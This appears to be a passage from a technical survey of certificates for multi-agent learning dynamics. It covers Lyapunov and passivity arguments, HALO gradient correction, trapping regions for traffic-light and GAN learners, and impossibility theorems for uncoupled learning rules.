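Competitors in a market have no reason to use the same learning rule. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) constructs one Lyapunov function for two-player zero-sum games that covers a family of best-response rules in any combination. One player may explore while the other doesn't, or one may observe its opponent's actions while the other sees only its own payoffs. Their step sizes may also differ, as long as both shrink to zero and their ratio converges to a positive number. The function adds the errors in the players' payoff estimates to the gains each player could still make by changing strategy, with the gains weighted by that ratio. If the payoffs don't quite sum to zero, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the mismatch.

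That proof still required analyzing the two players together, but passivity lets us analyze each rule alone. The idea comes from electrical circuits, where a passive component can't release more energy than it has taken in. Formally, a system with input $v$ and output $w$ is passive if it has a nonnegative storage function $S$ with $\dot S \le v\cdot w$. When two passive systems feed each other with suitable signs, each absorbs whatever energy the other gives up, so their total storage can't increase and serves as a Lyapunov function.

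Fox and Shamma (2013), in *Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity*, brought this to learning in games. One system is the game, which turns strategies into payoffs, and the other is the learning rule, which turns payoffs into strategies. They apply the condition to rates of change. For gradient learners the relevant payoff signal is $p_i = -\partial\ell_i/\partial\theta_i$, the direction in which player $i$ would like to move, and a learning rule passes if

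$$\dot S_i \le \dot\theta_i\cdot\dot p_i.$$

In a monotone game, $\sum_i\dot\theta_i\cdot\dot p_i \le 0$. Adding the players' conditions therefore gives $\sum_i\dot S_i \le 0$, whichever passive rule each player uses.

Plain gradient play, $\dot\theta_i = p_i$, passes with $S_i = \tfrac12\|p_i\|^2$. A learner that clips its gradient, a common way to prevent extreme updates, also passes. For one parameter and a clip at $\pm1$, its storage function is $\tfrac12p_i^2$ up to $|p_i| = 1$ and $|p_i| - \tfrac12$ beyond it. If the flipped two-learner pair has one learner of each kind, the sum of their storage functions falls at the rate $a(\dot x^2 + \dot y^2)$, and the pair converges for every coupling $b$. This combination needs no separate analysis, and adding a third learner would require a new storage function only for that learner.

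Some reasonable learning rules do not pass, including learning with momentum, which follows $\ddot\theta_i = -\dot\theta_i + p_i$, like a ball rolling with friction. In the flipped pair with $a = 1$, a learner with momentum converges if the other parameter stays fixed. But when both learners use momentum and $b = 1.5$, they spiral outward at a rate of about 0.18, although plain gradient learners would spiral in. Momentum delays each learner's response, so it keeps moving in its old direction after the other learner's parameter has changed.

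Passivity is the most useful certificate of the group for a designer who can't see inside other agents, because each developer could prove it for one learning rule and publish the result. The method also requires the game to be monotone, which depends on all the agents' payoffs together. In the original pair with $b = 1.5$, both gradient learners are passive, but the system diverges because the game isn't monotone. The argument also applies only in continuous time. In the $xy$ game, which is monotone, gradient play is passive but diverges at every finite step size, so a real algorithm needs a strict margin in either the game or the learning rules.

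### Changing the gradients to force a decrease

If no Lyapunov function decreases under the players' own learning rules, one can choose a function and alter the rules so that it decreases. *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot and a simulated human partner that learn to carry and push objects together. The method is called HALO (HALyPO in an earlier version).

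Let $u$ be the list of updates that the agents would make separately, each treating the other as part of a fixed environment, and let $u_{\text{team}}$ be the gradient of the team's common reward. HALO measures their disagreement by

$$V(\theta) = \tfrac12\|u - u_{\text{team}}\|^2,$$

and looks for the update $d$ closest to $u$ that satisfies $\nabla V\cdot d \le -\sigma V$ for a chosen $\sigma > 0$. If $u$ already satisfies this, the agents use it unchanged. Otherwise they subtract just enough of $\nabla V$:

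$$d = u - \frac{\nabla V\cdot u + \sigma V}{\|\nabla V\|^2}\,\nabla V.$$

For instance, let $V = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$, $\nabla V = (2, 0)$ and $u = (1, 1)$. The agents' separate updates would raise $V$ at rate 2. HALO replaces them with $d = (-0.25, 1)$, which lowers $V$ at rate 0.5. This reverses the direction of the first agent's update and leaves the second agent's unchanged.

In simulation, HALO succeeded in 86% of trials over nine scenarios, compared with 77% to 82% for three other methods for teams of unlike agents. Its final disagreement was 0.09, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative and 4.89 for the worst. Zhang, Niu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on one of the harder tasks, turning a long board. The success rate was 74.9% without any correction, 76.5% with $V$ added as a penalty in the loss, 79.5% with the projection alone, and 82.3% with the full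 method, which also adjusts the step size and alignment. Enforcing the condition by projection therefore raised the success rate more than encouraging it with a penalty, although the differences are not large compared with the spread between runs.

They also tested a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a real human partner, running five trials per task. HALO was slightly faster than the best alternative, taking 62 seconds rather than 65 to push an object through an opening, and each method dropped the long board in one of five trials. These trials show that the policy transfers to a real robot, but they can't test the certificate, because it concerns training in which a simulated partner's gradients are corrected, and that correction can't be applied to a person.

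The guarantee is narrower than "stable learning". It requires a step size of at most $2\sigma V/(\mathcal L\|d\|^2)$, where $\mathcal L$ bounds how fast $\nabla V$ changes. The permitted step shrinks as the disagreement shrinks, unless the updates shrink too. The correction is also impossible wherever $\nabla V = 0$ but $V > 0$, and the stated assumptions don't exclude such points. The code adds a small constant to the correction's denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the corrected update falls slightly short of the required decrease.

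If the agents share a reward and expectations are exact, each agent's own policy gradient points in the same direction as its part of the team gradient. The game is then a potential game and doesn't need this kind of correction. In the experiments, the two gradients presumably disagree because the agents train on approximate losses and noisy estimates. The success rates suggest that reducing this disagreement is worthwhile, but $V = 0$ means only that the agents follow the team's gradient, and their parameters may still be changing.

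HALO replaces the existing learners rather than certifying them. Computing $\nabla V$ requires every agent's parameters and a common objective, so HALO suits a developer who trains the whole team in one place. A firm whose pricing program competes with others could not use it, because the firm cannot correct its rivals' gradients.

### Trained certificates over policy parameters

Zhang, Niu and colleagues remark that few researchers have used Lyapunov functions to certify how policy parameters change in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The functions above were derived by hand or found by convex optimization, but in principle a neural network could be trained to represent one. Gradient play is an ordinary differential equation, and the spiral game has two parameters, so a learner and a verifier could search for $V$ exactly as they do for a pendulum.

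The obstacle is the number of variables. Two small policies with 5,000 weights each make a system of 10,000 variables, and general-purpose verifiers struggle with ten variables. Höhener and Bichler could compute their certificates for competing firms partly because all the firms shared one parameter vector. The distance function and the semidefinite programs avoid this problem because they use only $\mu$ and $L$, but for neural policies somebody would first have to prove that a positive $\mu$ exists, at least in a region around the equilibrium that the learners never leave.

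## Keeping learning inside a safe region when it does not converge

No Lyapunov function can prove convergence for learners that cycle forever, but their behavior may still be acceptable. Traffic lights that keep adjusting their timings, for example, don't need to settle as long as every direction always gets enough green time. In *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023) aim to prove only that the learners never leave a chosen set of joint policies. This set is like the safe set of a barrier function, but it constrains policy parameters instead of physical states.

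### Checking only the edge

Write the learning rule as $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,g(\theta_k)$, where $g$ lists the update directions of all the agents. (For gradient play, $g = -F$.) A trapping region is a closed and bounded set $T$ of joint policies with

$$\theta + \eta\,g(\theta) \in \operatorname{int} T \quad \text{for every } \theta \in T,$$

where $\operatorname{int} T$ is $T$ without its edge. Every step from $T$ lands inside $T$, so learning that starts there never leaves. If $T$ is also convex, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it contains an equilibrium, a joint policy with $g = 0$. Learning may never reach this equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

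For small steps, checking the edge of $T$ is enough. A small step can cross the edge only from a point close to it, and because $g$ is continuous, an update that points inward at the edge also points inward near it.

Safety limits often give each parameter a range, so $T$ is a box. The condition is then that each parameter's update must be negative when the parameter is at its upper limit and positive when it is at its lower limit, whatever values the other parameters take within their ranges.

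In an example from Czechowski and Oliehoek, two firms set their outputs $x$ and $y$ by following the gradients of their own profits, which gives the updates

$$g_1 = 0.5 - 2x - 0.2y, \qquad g_2 = 0.5 - 2y - 0.1x.$$

Let $x$ range from 0.15 to 0.3 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.3. At $x = 0.15$ the first firm's update is at least 0.14, and at $x = 0.3$ it is at most $-0.12$. The second firm's update is at least 0.27 at $y = 0.1$ and at most $-0.115$ at $y = 0.3$. The updates point inward on all four edges of this rectangle, so neither firm's output ever falls to zero.

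The check for each firm uses that firm's learning rule and the other firm's range, but not the other firm's learning rule. This is assume-guarantee reasoning applied to learning. It supports Czechowski and Oliehoek's suggestion that a road authority could approve the learning algorithms of automated road users before deployment. However, every agent has to pass, because each check assumes that all the others stay within their ranges.

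### How large a step may be

Let $m$ be the smallest inward update on any face of the box, $L$ a limit on how much the updates change per unit of distance, and $G$ the largest update anywhere in the box. The published theorem allows any step size

$$\eta < \frac{m}{L\,G}.$$

A parameter whose update points toward a limit must be at least $m/L$ away from it, and a step of length at most $\eta G$ can't cover that distance.

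A short calculation gives a much better bound. Suppose a parameter is a distance $d$ below its upper limit. At the limit itself, with the other parameters unchanged, its update would be at most $-m$, so its present update is at most $-m + Ld$. After the step its distance from the limit is at least

$$d - \eta(Ld - m) = (1 - \eta L)\,d + \eta m,$$

which is positive for every $\eta \le 1/L$. The margin $m$ has to be positive, but its size no longer matters. In addition, $L$ now has to cover only how fast a parameter's update changes with that parameter itself. For the two firms $L = 2$, so any step size up to 0.5 is safe, compared with the published limit of 0.0025.

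The same calculation covers agents with different step sizes and agents that update at different times, because each check already allows for every value the other parameters can take. It also covers noisy updates if the noise is always smaller than $m$. Many of the convergence certificates for learning assumed that all agents use the same rule and step size, so a trapping region requires weaker assumptions in this respect.

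### Two learners that never quite settle

The main worked example in Czechowski and Oliehoek is a simplified generative adversarial network, in which one learner produces data and the other tries to tell it from real data. With $\varepsilon > 0$, the losses are

$$\ell_1 = x^4 + \varepsilon xy, \qquad \ell_2 = y^4 - \varepsilon xy,$$

and gradient descent gives

$$g_1 = -4x^3 - \varepsilon y, \qquad g_2 = -4y^3 + \varepsilon x.$$

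The coupling is that of the $xy$ game, and the fourth powers pull each parameter back toward zero.

Take the square where $x$ and $y$ both lie between $-r$ and $r$. On the face $x = r$, the most dangerous point is $y = -r$, where $g_1 = -r(4r^2 - \varepsilon)$. By symmetry the other three faces have the same margin, so

$$m = r(4r^2 - \varepsilon),$$

which is positive when $r > \tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $r = \sqrt\varepsilon$ the margin is $3\varepsilon^{3/2}$. Since $g_1$ changes with $x$ at a rate of at most $12r^2 = 12\varepsilon$, this square traps the learners for every step size up to $1/(12\varepsilon)$.

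Czechowski and Oliehoek present this system as one for which no Lyapunov function can exist. That is true of the algorithm, but the continuous equation has a simple one. With $V = x^2 + y^2$ the coupling terms cancel and

$$\dot V = -8(x^4 + y^4),$$

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. A finite step adds an overshoot:

$$V_{k+1} = V_k - 8\eta(x^4 + y^4) + \eta^2\|g\|^2.$$

Close to the origin the fourth powers are negligible and $\|g\|^2$ is about $\varepsilon^2 V$. Each step therefore multiplies $V$ by about $1 + \varepsilon^2\eta^2$, and the equilibrium repels the learners for every step size. (The published proof has $1 + \varepsilon\eta$, which overstates the growth but doesn't affect the conclusion.)

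The learners end up on a cycle where the inward pull balances the overshoot. On a circle of radius $R$, the average of $x^4 + y^4$ is $\tfrac34R^4$. Setting $6\eta R^4 = \eta^2\varepsilon^2R^2$ gives

$$R \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{\eta/6}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the cycle's radius is about 0.0004, and learners that start well inside it need about 1.5 billion steps to double their distance from the origin. For most practical purposes these learners converge, so a trapping square of half-width 0.1 is a very loose bound on where they end up. The Lyapunov function gives a much tighter bound if we don't require it to decrease in a small region around the equilibrium. Because $x^4 + y^4 \ge \tfrac12V^2$, $V$ falls at every step while the distance exceeds about $\tfrac12\varepsilon\sqrt\eta$, here 0.0005. This is ultimate boundedness, as in the case of unpredictable neighbours.

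A small change to the losses makes a better case for trapping regions. Subtract $0.06x^2$ from the first loss and $0.06y^2$ from the second, and let $\varepsilon = 0.24$. Then

$$\dot V = 0.24V - 8(x^4 + y^4).$$

This is positive whenever the distance from the origin is below 0.17 (except at the origin itself) and negative whenever it is above 0.25. The system has no other equilibrium, so the learners circle the origin forever, no matter how small their steps are. No Lyapunov function can prove that they converge, even in continuous time. But the updates point inward on every square with half-width above 0.3, and learners that start inside a square of half-width 0.35 stay there for step sizes up to 0.74.

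Other shapes can fit more closely. If a region has a smooth edge, the update must point inward at every point on that edge. In this example, a disc of radius 0.25 works if the steps are small enough. Trapping regions can also contain chaotic learning, which never settles into a regular cycle. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) gives hand-derived intervals that such learning cannot leave.

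### Proving the inequality on every face

When the formulas are less convenient, Czechowski and Oliehoek use branch-and-bound on the faces of the box. Starting with the whole face, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the update at the centre of the piece.
2. If it is zero or points outward, stop, because the box is not a trapping region.
3. If it points inward by more than $L$ times half the piece's diameter, accept the whole piece. The update can't change sign between the centre and the edge of the piece.
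4. Otherwise, cut the piece in half along its longest side and check both halves.

If the algorithm accepts every piece of every face, the box is a trapping region for small enough steps.

In the original quartic example with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the update on the face $x = 0.1$ of the square with half-width 0.1 is $-0.004 - 0.03y$. If $L$ limits the update's rate of change across both parameters, then $L = 12r^2 + \varepsilon = 0.15$. The update at the centre of the face is $-0.004$, which is smaller in size than $L$ times half the diameter, 0.015, so the algorithm has to cut the face. It finishes with seven segments, the shortest next to the corner $y = -0.1$, where the margin is smallest. However, only $y$ changes along this face, and the update changes with $y$ at a rate of 0.03. With $L = 0.03$, the face passes without a cut.

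The next table shows hand checks of the published results. The last two columns give the theorem's limit $m/(LG)$, computed with exact values, and the simpler limit $1/(12r^2)$.

| Half-width $r$ | $\varepsilon$ | Exact margin $m$ | Reported step limit | Theorem's limit, exact | Simpler limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0046 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0079 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
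| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 0.95 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | $10^{-17}$ | none | none |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.00046 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.00020 | 0.051 | 2.1 |

In six of the seven cases, the square is a trapping region and the reported limit is safe, though 50 to 1,000 times smaller than the theorem allows. This is probably because Czechowski and Oliehoek computed the limit from quantities in the algorithm, which may include cruder margins than the exact ones.

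When $\varepsilon = 0.04$, by contrast, the square doesn't meet the definition, because the first update at the corner $(0.1, -0.1)$ is $-4(0.1)^3 + 0.04(0.1)$, which is exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm would keep cutting the segment next to that corner forever, a possibility mentioned in the published proof. In double-precision arithmetic, however, $4(0.1)^3 - 0.04(0.1)$ gives a positive margin of about $9\times10^{-19}$, so the reported success, with its step limit of $10^{-17}$, looks like a rounding effect. The error does little harm here, since learners at that corner can touch the edge but not cross it. But a verifier that accepts a zero margin is not sound, and rounding in the safe direction would prevent the error.

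### Four traffic lights

In their second experiment, Czechowski and Oliehoek had no formula for the updates. The experiment uses four intersections at the corners of a rectangle, each 200 metres from its nearest neighbours. Each divides a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic, and its only parameter is how many seconds of green the first direction gets. The proposed trapping region is $[20, 40]^4$, which gives every direction at least 20 seconds of green.

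The traffic simulator SUMO runs two hours of traffic for each choice of timings. Each intersection tries to minimise the total time that vehicles spend on the roads leading to it, and estimates the gradient of this total by changing its own timing by 0.1 seconds. One stream of traffic is twice as heavy as the others.

Czechowski and Oliehoek checked 125 evenly spaced points on each of the eight faces, and the update pointed inward at all of them. The check took about half an hour on 32 processors. Simulating 500 learning steps took about eight hours, because the steps have to run one after another. The check used more processor time in total, about 16 hours compared with 8 for each simulated trajectory. The four trajectories they plotted started on the edge of the region and stayed inside.

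For these samples to amount to a proof, we need a bound on how fast the updates vary. Let $m$ now be the smallest update at any sampled point, and $D$ the largest distance from any point on a face to the nearest sample. Their theorem requires

$$L < m/D.$$

If the five values in each direction run from 20 to 40, neighbouring samples are 5 seconds apart, and the centre of a grid cell is 4.3 seconds from the nearest sample. The update may then change by at most $m/4.3$ per second of green time. Czechowski and Oliehoek report neither $L$ nor $m$ for this experiment. They expect the reward to be continuous but have no formula for it, so the theorem does not apply. Their conclusion that every trajectory starting in the region stays there is plausible but unproven.

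Such a bound would also be hard to find. A simulator moves individual vehicles, so a slightly longer green phase may let one more car through and make the total waiting time jump. Dividing the change by 0.1 to estimate the gradient makes the jump ten times larger. If the estimated update jumps, no finite $L$ exists, and one would have to smooth the reward or bound the jumps separately.

Checking only the edge can also take more checks than covering the whole region. Each face has one dimension fewer than the region, but a box with $N$ parameters has $2N$ faces. Here the faces required 1,000 checks, while a grid with the same spacing over the whole region has only 625 points. The edge needs fewer checks only when the grid has more than $2N$ points in each direction.

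### From a few parameters to a network's last layer

The computation needed for a rigorous check grows exponentially with the number of parameters, $N$. In the worst case, the check divides a box with sides of length 1 into about $2N\,(L/2m)^{N-1}$ pieces. With $L/2m = 10$, that is 8,000 pieces for four parameters and 20 billion for ten. The published bound, proportional to $N\,(\log(L/2m))^{N-1}$, is lower because its logarithm counts rounds of cutting, and each round doubles the number of pieces.

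Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that the agents could still be large neural networks if they retrain only the last layer during operation. This helps if the last layer is tiny, but even a modest policy network with 64 units before its output and two outputs has 130 parameters in that layer, so two such agents have 260 in total. Cutting one face once along each of its dimensions would produce about $10^{78}$ pieces. For this to work with ordinary networks, the faces would have to pass the check with almost no cuts.

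Interval arithmetic, which gives quick but loose bounds over a whole box of states, might make this possible. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends such bounds to training. It starts with a box of possible parameters, bounds the gradient for every parameter setting in the box and every permitted change to the training data, and obtains a new box containing every possible result of the next step. A similar bound on the gradient could cover a whole face in one pass, whatever its dimension.

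The method covers one learner over a finite number of steps and assumes a fixed starting point and a fixed order of data. The boxes can also become much larger than the set of parameters that training can reach. To extend the method to several learners, one could treat the others' influence on each learner as a bounded change to its data, but this appears to be untested. Work since 2023 has mostly developed related ideas for a single learner.

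### Forcing the learners to stay inside

A developer who can change the learning rules can guarantee that each agent's parameters stay in the box by clipping them to their permitted ranges after every step, without proving that the updates point inward. Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Anytime Solvers for Variational Inequalities*, design a smoother alternative to clipping for games. Their rule changes the gradient update as little as possible while satisfying a barrier condition on the players' choices. If each player has separate limits, a player at distance $d$ from its limit may approach it at a speed of at most $\alpha d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, an update that would have moved toward the limit at speed 0.5 slows to 0.1.

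The permitted set is forward-invariant whether or not the game is monotone, but the proof of convergence requires monotonicity. The proof also covers only continuous time, and Allibhoy and Cortés leave the formal analysis of finite steps to later work. Trapping regions remain useful where nobody can impose such a rule on all the learners.

Keeping the parameters in a box helps only if the policies in the box are acceptable. This is obvious for the traffic lights, because the parameter is the green time itself, but it has to be proved for a neural policy. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest box around a trained model in which every parameter setting keeps a required level of accuracy on an earlier task. Later training can use any algorithm, as long as it moves the parameters back into the box after each update.

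Their experiments give some support to the last-layer suggestion. The guarantees were strong enough to be informative both when they retrained only the final linear layer of an image classifier and when they retrained a linear layer on top of the frozen outputs of language models. Interval bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. However, each test used one model and fixed data, so no other agent could change the task.

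*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning. A person or program labels the unsafe actions in every state of a small grid world. The method then finds a box of parameters in which the policy's most probable action is always safe. If at most $M$ actions are safe in any state, this is guaranteed when the safe actions in each state have a total probability above $M/(M+1)$. With three safe actions, for instance, the total is above three quarters, so at least one safe action has a probability above one quarter, while the unsafe actions together have less than one quarter.

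In one test, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes and then retrained on a lake with different holes. After ordinary retraining, 10% of runs on the original lake were safe, and a penalty on changing important parameters raised this to 60%. With the box, every run was safe. All three methods solved the new lake every time. The proof needs a finite list of states and a label marking whether each action is safe. With several agents, an action's safety can depend on what the others do, so the labels would have to cover joint actions.

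A trapping region can also connect the learning dynamics to the state dynamics. Suppose that one barrier function $h(x)$, where $x$ is again the physical state, satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f\big(x, \pi_{\theta_1}(x), \dots, \pi_{\theta_N}(x)\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in T.$$

Because $h$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, learning adds no term to the derivative of $h$. If the learners can't leave $T$, the physical state stays safe however fast they learn and whether or not they converge. But the verifier has to treat the policy parameters as extra inputs. This adds two variables for two robots that each adjust one safety distance, and 260 for the two small policies above. With 260 extra variables, the bounds may be too loose to prove anything unless $T$ is very small.

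## What no certificate can establish

A search for a certificate may fail because the network is too small or the verifier runs out of time. Some searches fail for deeper reasons, and it helps to separate four obstacles:

1. The property is false, so no certificate exists. No function can prove that the two learners with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$ converge, because they don't.
2. A certificate exists but proves less than we want. In the $xy$ game, $x^2 + y^2$ proves that continuous gradient play stays bounded, but not that it converges.
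3. No algorithm can decide the question for every system in the class.
4. An algorithm exists but is too slow. Checking a ReLU Lyapunov function, for instance, is co-NP-complete.

### Learning without knowing the other players' payoffs

The instability of the two learners might seem to be a fault of gradient descent that a cleverer rule could fix. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a very broad class of rules has the same trouble. They call a learning rule uncoupled if it has the form

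$$\dot x_i = g_i(x; u_i),$$

where $x$ lists all the players' current strategies and $u_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function (the negative of its loss). A player may react to what the others do, but not to their payoffs. Gradient play and best-response rules are uncoupled, and a firm that can observe its rivals' prices but not their profit functions has no other choice.

The theorem covers every uncoupled rule in which $g_i$ has continuous derivatives, whether or not players try to increase their payoffs. It concerns families of games in which every game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. A rule succeeds on a family if, in every game, play stays at the equilibrium once there, every trajectory converges to it, and small deviations die out exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give two families on which no such rule succeeds.

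Their first proof also works for the earlier pair of learners, with losses $\tfrac12ax^2 + bxy$ and $\tfrac12ay^2 + bxy$. Suppose that a rule succeeds on all games of this kind, including those where a learner ignores the other. Keep the first learner's loss and change the second's to $\tfrac12a(y-c)^2$, so that the second learner simply wants $y = c$. The equilibrium is now $y = c$ and $x = -bc/a$, and the first learner's rule must rest there. The first learner can't see that the other's loss has changed, so its rule is the same function in the original game. Since $c$ can be any number,

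$$g_1(-by/a,\; y) = 0 \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Differentiating gives $\partial g_1/\partial y = (b/a)\,\partial g_1/\partial x$. When the second learner ignores the first, stability requires $\partial g_1/\partial x$ to be some negative number $-p$. The same argument with the roles reversed gives $\partial g_2/\partial y = -q$. Back in the original game, the matrix of partial derivatives, or Jacobian, at the origin is therefore

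$$\begin{pmatrix} -p & -pb/a \\ -qb/a & -q \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $pq(1 - b^2/a^2)$. This is negative when $|b| > a$, so the equilibrium is unstable. Any smooth uncoupled rule that handles the easy games must fail on the hard one.

Hart and Mas-Colell let each player choose a point in a disc instead of a number. Best responses this steep would create extra equilibria on a bounded interval, but in a disc, rotating the best responses near the edge can avoid them.

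Their second proof uses a three-player game from James Jordan (1993). Each player has two actions, and player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for taking the first action while the next player takes the second, 1 for the reverse, and nothing for a match. All the $a_i$ are close to 1. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ takes the first action.

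At the equilibrium every player is indifferent between the two actions, which requires $x_{i+1} = a_i/(1+a_i)$. Player 1's equilibrium strategy thus depends on $a_3$, which only player 3 knows. If $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $a_3$ varies, the equilibrium moves along the line $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Player 1's rule must therefore leave $x_1$ unchanged at every point of that line near the centre, so $\partial g_1/\partial x_1 = 0$ there. The same holds for the other two players, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero. The eigenvalues then sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts. Under gradient play with every $a_i = 1$, for example, most small deviations spiral outward and grow like $e^t$.

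A rule that moves every $x_i$ to $\tfrac12$ would solve that one game. But if $a_3$ is 1.1, the equilibrium has $x_1 = 0.524$, and the rule misses it. The theorem applies to rules that must work for a range of games around Jordan's game, however small that range is.

Common learning rules do even worse in finite games. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) cites results showing that several families of rules can converge robustly only to strict equilibria, where each player has a single best action.

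The theorem doesn't contradict the Lyapunov functions for zero-sum and potential games, because in two-player games of these types a player's own payoffs carry information about the other's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. In these equilibria, a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that either the equilibrium or the learning rule must involve some coordination.

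### What memory adds

The rules above have no memory beyond the players' current strategies. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, give each player additional internal variables and call the resulting rules higher-order. In Jordan's game, let $p_i = 1 - 2x_{i+1}$ be the advantage of player $i$'s first action over the second. The player can track it with a variable $z_i$ and follow

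$$\dot z_i = 10(p_i - z_i), \qquad \dot x_i = p_i + 5(p_i - z_i).$$

Since $10(p_i - z_i)$ estimates how fast $p_i$ is changing, the player in effect responds to the advantage expected half a time unit ahead. Small deviations now shrink at a rate of at least 0.95. The rule is still uncoupled, but the Jacobian has three extra diagonal entries of $-10$, so its eigenvalues sum to $-30$ instead of zero.

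Toonsi and Shamma proved that this works for many games besides Jordan's. They start from replicator dynamics, in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the player's average. If a finite game has an isolated equilibrium where every player uses every action with positive probability, and it meets a regularity condition that almost all games meet, then some higher-order version of replicator dynamics makes that equilibrium locally exponentially stable. The same version also works for all sufficiently similar games. The proof treats the internal variables as controllers that each observe only one player's payoffs, then applies known conditions for when such controllers can stabilise a system.

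The result is local, and the controllers depend on the game. Toonsi and Shamma use two four-player games with the same payoff matrices to show that no choice of controllers works for all games. In the cyclic game, each player's payoff depends on the next player's strategy, and player 4's depends on player 1's. In the pairwise game, the payoffs of players 1 and 4 depend on each other's strategies, as do those of players 2 and 3.

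Each player observes only payoffs, so the learning rules are the same functions in both games. Switching games makes player 1 respond to player 4 instead of player 2, and player 3 to player 2 instead of player 4. With two actions each, this swaps two columns of the Jacobian and reverses the sign of its determinant. (With $\ell$ actions there are $\ell - 1$ swaps, so the argument works only for even $\ell$.) All stable matrices of the same size have determinants of the same sign, because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. A rule that is exponentially stable at the mixed equilibrium of one game therefore can't be exponentially stable at the mixed equilibrium of the other, however many internal variables it has.

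Memory can also make a rule choose badly when payoffs are fixed. Consider two players who each earn 1 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. In the game's mixed equilibrium, both choose by tossing a coin. Toonsi and Shamma stabilise this equilibrium, but they prove that doing so with rules like replicator dynamics requires unstable internal variables. When player 1's first action always pays 1 and the second always pays nothing, their rule drifts to the second. There is little reason to want the coin-toss equilibrium, since it pays each player, on average, half of what they would earn by agreeing on an action. Stabilising mixed equilibria of zero-sum games doesn't require unstable variables, at least when the higher-order rule builds on a form of gradient play.

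Randomness offers another way around the 2003 theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied players who may choose at random and remember recent rounds. Remembering one round isn't enough in general, but remembering two is enough for any game with a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Each player repeats their action if no one changed action between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response. Otherwise, they pick an action at random. Eventually the group plays a pure equilibrium twice in a row, and then stays there forever.

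This is exhaustive search, and it is slow. Ten players with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. If only one is an equilibrium, the players need about 3.5 billion rounds on average to play it twice in a row, or 110 years at one round per second.

### A loop of equilibria

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the uncoupled assumption, so players may know each other's payoffs. It allows any deterministic rule that moves the joint strategy continuously and depends only on the joint strategy's current value. Its theorem uses chain recurrence, a loose form of cycling. A state is chain recurrent if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every time $\tau$, one can return to it by following the dynamics for stretches of at least $\tau$, with a jump of at most $\varepsilon$ after each stretch.

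Milionis and colleagues define three types of dynamics for a game. In Type I, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. In Type II, the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. Type III requires

$$\text{set of Nash equilibria} = \text{set of chain recurrent states},$$

which leaves no room for cycles elsewhere. The theorem states that some game admits no Type III dynamics.

The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. Imagine a rubber band lying along this loop. The strategy space has no holes, so the band can shrink to a point inside it. Under Type III dynamics, there would be a time $T$ by which every starting strategy is inside a thin tube around the loop. Now run the dynamics for time $T$ from every stage of the shrinking. All the stages end up inside the tube. The first still winds once around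 it, because the dynamics keep the loop on itself, and the last is still a point. But a band that winds around a ring-shaped tube can't shrink to a point without leaving the tube, which is a contradiction. (The published proof compares algebraic invariants that detect such holes.)

The theorem rules out less than it may seem to. A simple flow on a disc shows the difference:

$$\dot x = 0, \qquad \dot y = 1 - x^2 - y^2.$$

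Every point on the edge of the disc is a rest point, and every other point moves straight up toward the upper edge, so all trajectories converge to rest points. However, a state just inside the lower edge crosses the whole disc before it settles, and tiny jumps could then carry it back down along the edge to cross again. Every point of the disc is therefore chain recurrent.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, discuss this example and restate the theorem in terms of certificates. They require every Nash equilibrium to be a rest point, and the certificate to be a continuous function that decreases over time everywhere outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. No such function exists for their game or for the disc, where it would have to be lower on the upper edge than on the lower edge, yet constant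 around the whole edge.

The obstacle also disappears in nondegenerate games, which include almost all games and have only isolated equilibria. In such a game, one can pick an equilibrium $z$ and move straight toward it, slowing to a stop at any other equilibrium on the way. The distance to $z$ is then a Lyapunov function in the sense of the 2023 theorem. But this method requires finding $z first, so it hardly counts as learning.

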